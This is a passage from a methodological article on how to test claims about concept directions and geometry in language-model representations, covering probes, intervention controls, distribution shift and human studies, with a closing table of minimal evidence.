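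Even a direction that decodes a concept from new inputs may not be the only one that does. Naowarat and colleagues call a probe's accuracy inside the subspace "retention" and its accuracy on the remaining directions "leakage". If the second coordinate of the running example were a copy of the first, the first would have perfect retention but equally high leakage, so it would be misleading to describe the geometry of "the" direction for the class.

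In BERT, on short biographies labeled by gender and profession, the directions found by logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and by LEACE had equally high retention. Leakage was near its minimum for LEACE but high for logistic regression, so the representation holds the same information in several places.

A subspace that contained one concept more fully was also not reliably more separate from the other concept. Both gender subspaces were well separated from profession despite their different leakage. The LEACE subspace for profession contained profession more completely than the logistic-regression subspace, but erasing it damaged information about gender, while erasing the logistic-regression subspace did not. Gender could also be partly decoded from both profession subspaces, whereas the single gender direction revealed little about 28 professions. Researchers who claim that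 two concepts are separate therefore need to test each concept's subspace against the other concept. These results cover only two concepts in one model, but they are enough to refute a general rule that fuller containment predicts separation.

### Compare with a simpler predictor

A geometric statistic may predict behavior only because both depend on something easier to measure, such as a model's loss, its size or the length of a text. In the study of 108 small language models, effective rank added less than 1% to what size, compute and training text already explained about loss.

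*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports that language models separate harmful from harmless prompts less well in languages with little training data than in English, and attributes the models' failure to refuse harmful requests to this weaker separation. But poor understanding of a language would probably cause both the weaker separation and the failure to refuse.

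The partial correlation between separation $x$ and refusal $y$ measures what remains after accounting for general skill in a language, $z$:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose separation and refusal had a correlation of 0.8 across languages, and each had a correlation of 0.9 with the model's skill in the language. The partial correlation between separation and refusal, controlling for skill, would be −0.05, so separation would add almost nothing to a prediction of refusal based on skill. Measuring the model's loss in each language, or its accuracy on harmless questions, would show whether real data look like this.

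A simpler explanation can also concern the method. Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another. It did better than an ordinary rotation in 50.3% of 68 comparisons. When they kept the eigenvalues used for whitening but replaced the principal directions with random ones, it did better in 51.0%. The average improvement was close to zero in both cases, so there was no benefit to attribute to the supposedly meaningful directions.

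A correlation across four models must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is 0.71 with eight models and 0.51 with 15. These thresholds assume independent models, but models from the same family share data, architecture and training recipes. Nine of the 17 models in the study by Acharya and colleagues are Qwen models, so a pattern found in most of the 17 could largely reflect one developer's choices.

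Choosing the layer after seeing the results makes a strong chance correlation more likely. Suppose a researcher has ten models, tries 32 layers and reports the layer whose statistic best matches accuracy. If the layers were independent and the statistic had no relation to accuracy, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.7 in absolute value. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real problem is smaller, but it remains. Researchers can avoid it by fixing the layer before they start, for instance at two thirds of the model's depth, or by choosing the layer on one set of models and reporting the correlation on another.

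Comparing many models at a fixed layer doesn't remove the effect of training settings such as batch size, so the models should also share a training recipe or differ in only one setting at a time.

### Intervene

Interventions test whether a network uses a direction, and they need controls too. Sakata and colleagues tried to change the parent that a model assigns to an item by subtracting the direction for the current parent and adding the direction for another at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56% of cases. Random directions of the same length did so in 0.14% of cases, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. The new parent ranked first among all the options, a stricter test, in 31% of cases, up from 1%.

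An intervention should also preserve answers it isn't meant to change. When the researchers changed a city's country to another in the same region, the model should still have named the same region and continent. A simple method based on average representations preserved these answers best, but it was also the worst at changing answers that should have changed. An intervention that does nothing preserves every answer, so a preservation score is meaningful only alongside a score for intended changes. The researchers' own method preserved 85% of the shared answers. When they changed a city's country to one on another continent, the model also changed the continent in 63% of cases, although they had edited only the country.

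Sakata and colleagues invert the learned map and keep only its $k$ strongest directions. Both the recovery of parents and the interventions worked best when $k$ was about 150 to 250, out of 4,096 possible directions. Inverting a map divides by its strength along each direction, so weak directions magnify estimation errors. The peak may mark the point where these errors outweigh the added information, so it doesn't show that the model uses about 200 dimensions for hierarchies. The agreement between the two scores is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the same vectors. Sakata and colleagues describe the search over $k$ as an after-the-fact analysis of the test data.

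Still, a count like this has an advantage over effective rank and the participation ratio because it depends on how well the retained directions work, not just on their variance. Repeating the search on new hierarchies and comparing the peak with the same model's effective rank would show whether effective rank predicts anything about the directions the model needs.

The strength of an intervention can determine its result. Acharya and colleagues split concept vectors into parts along high-variance and low-variance directions and added each part to a model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-variance part damaged the model's text predictions two to three times as much as the low-variance part, which they take as a reason for models to keep concepts in the low-variance directions. They found a similar asymmetry in two Llama models but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-3B, the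 low-variance part did far more damage at high strength. They disclose that they chose which strengths to report after seeing the full range of results. Choosing the strength on some concepts and testing it on others would have given a fairer estimate.

Adding a large vector shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the network normally relies on it. Swapping the value along that direction between two real inputs is better evidence, because it keeps the representation closer to what the network usually processes.

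### Change the geometry through training

Some researchers claim that the geometry itself, not just one direction, affects behavior. To test this, they have to change the geometry without changing what the network has learned. A better score on the statistic need not improve behavior. In the running example, a network that uses only the first coordinate gives the same answers however noisy the other coordinates are.

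In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined how 23 language models organize moral concepts. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect that people consider some acts more typical of a category than others. They report that training models to give the right answers doesn't change how the models organize these concepts, but that training the representations directly makes models more robust to adversarial prompts, which are designed to make them misbehave.

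Better robustness after such training would not by itself show that the geometry caused it. To rearrange a model's moral categories, researchers have to provide information about which acts belong together and how typical each is. That information might improve behavior even if the final arrangement of the representations had no effect. Extra training could also make the model more cautious in general, which would look like robustness if researchers measured only refusals of harmful requests.

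Two comparison models would help separate these explanations. One would learn the same categories and typicality ratings through its written answers, with the same examples and amount of training. If it became equally robust without the change in geometry, the added information would be the more likely cause. The other would receive the same geometric training, but with acts assigned to categories at random, to measure the effect of the training procedure alone. Researchers could also move the improved model's representations back toward their old arrangement while it runs. If this reduced robustness more than an equally large random change did, the case for geometry would be considerably stronger.

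Ordinary training improves answers without changing the moral categories. A model can therefore behave correctly on familiar questions without the expected geometry, so any benefit of that geometry has to show up on unfamiliar ones.

### Repeat under distribution shift

A concept may be decodable, and an intervention may work, only because some other cue accompanies the label in the data. The Waterbirds classifier, for instance, failed when birds no longer appeared on their usual backgrounds. Researchers should repeat the tests on data where the most likely cue no longer matches the label.

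Two probes are more informative than one here. The first is trained on the original data and left unchanged, and the second is trained on part of the new data. If only the second works, either the information is still present in another form, or the first probe relied on a cue that doesn't carry over to the new data. If neither works despite enough data, a linear probe can't recover the concept in the new setting.

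Decoding can transfer to a new domain much better than intervention does. Sakata and colleagues learned their map on one domain, such as places, and applied it to another, such as people. The map often still recovered parents fairly well, but interventions succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. A researcher who tested only decoding would have concluded that the model uses one general code for hierarchies, but the directions that affect its answers seem largely specific to each domain.

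It is also useful to move from artificial to real text. Scherbakov and colleagues searched large samples of chat conversations and web pages for the passages that scored highest on each concept vector, then had a language model judge the top candidates. In each of three model families, the judge confirmed at least one example of each of the 1,036 concepts, and at least 64 examples of more than 900. The vectors clearly respond to something beyond the synthetic stories. But a random direction would also turn up examples of common properties such as formal language, so researchers should compare these counts with those from random directions.

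### Test whether people understand the result

No geometric measure or intervention shows that a person can understand a concept. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) assigned each word's representation to one vector from a learned list and treated each vector as a concept. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors, removed concepts from representations, asked four language models to judge how well the concepts explained predictions, and ran a study with people.

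The cosine similarities measure only whether the vectors are geometrically distinct, so the other tests have to supply the evidence of meaning.

In the human study, 14 participants saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and guessed whether the model had called each review positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with the new method and 54% with an older clustering method; chance was 50%. The language-model judges also preferred the new method, with an average rating of 1.89 against 1.68.

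This is a sensible test because participants had to predict the model's behavior, including its mistakes, not just say whether a word cloud looked meaningful. One weakness is that it used only 19 reviews. Participants agreed closely with one another about the new method's word clouds, so 14 answers to the same review provide little more information than one. If each review counts as one answer, the results are roughly 15 against 10 correct out of 19, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. A participant could also guess correctly from a few positive or negative words without understanding how the model reached its answer.

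No single version of the method did best on both tests. Garg and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the initial list of vectors. When they removed concepts, standard clustering gave the largest effects in seven of 12 settings. The language-model judges slightly preferred a version that clusters by angle, which won 62.5% of its comparisons, compared with 58.3% for standard clustering. The main removal results come from standard clustering, while the main judge ratings come from clustering by angle.

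The removal test is also weaker evidence of use than it appears. It measured how well a separate probe could predict the correct label after the removal, not whether the language model changed its answer. For film reviews in RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell to 6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The removal had moved most representations to the wrong side of the probe's boundary, but they still contained the information, since reversing all of the probe's answers would have made it 94% accurate.

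The language-model judges and the participants agreed on a single comparison between two methods, which is too little to justify replacing people with language models. A stronger study would use many more inputs, have people and language models assess the same concepts, and include random concepts that should fail.

### The least evidence for each claim

The table lists the minimum for each of the four claims that researchers make about concepts.

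| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with and without the concept differ in this sample | The statistic falls clearly outside its range under shuffled labels, and the shuffles repeat any search over layers or settings | Distinct patches in a t-SNE plot, or a large distance without a null model |
| The concept is decodable from new inputs | A probe beats guessing on new inputs that played no part in choosing it, including inputs where obvious cues don't match the label | Low effective rank, a high coding rate reduction or a high separability ratio |
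| The network uses the concept | Swapping or removing the concept on new inputs changes the network's own output as predicted, more than an equally large random change does, and mostly spares unrelated answers | High probe accuracy, or a correlation between geometry and performance across models |
| A person can understand the concept | People predict the feature's activity or the model's behavior on enough new inputs, and do better than with a random or misleading explanation | Geometrically distinct vectors, participants' confidence, or language-model judges that nobody has checked against people |
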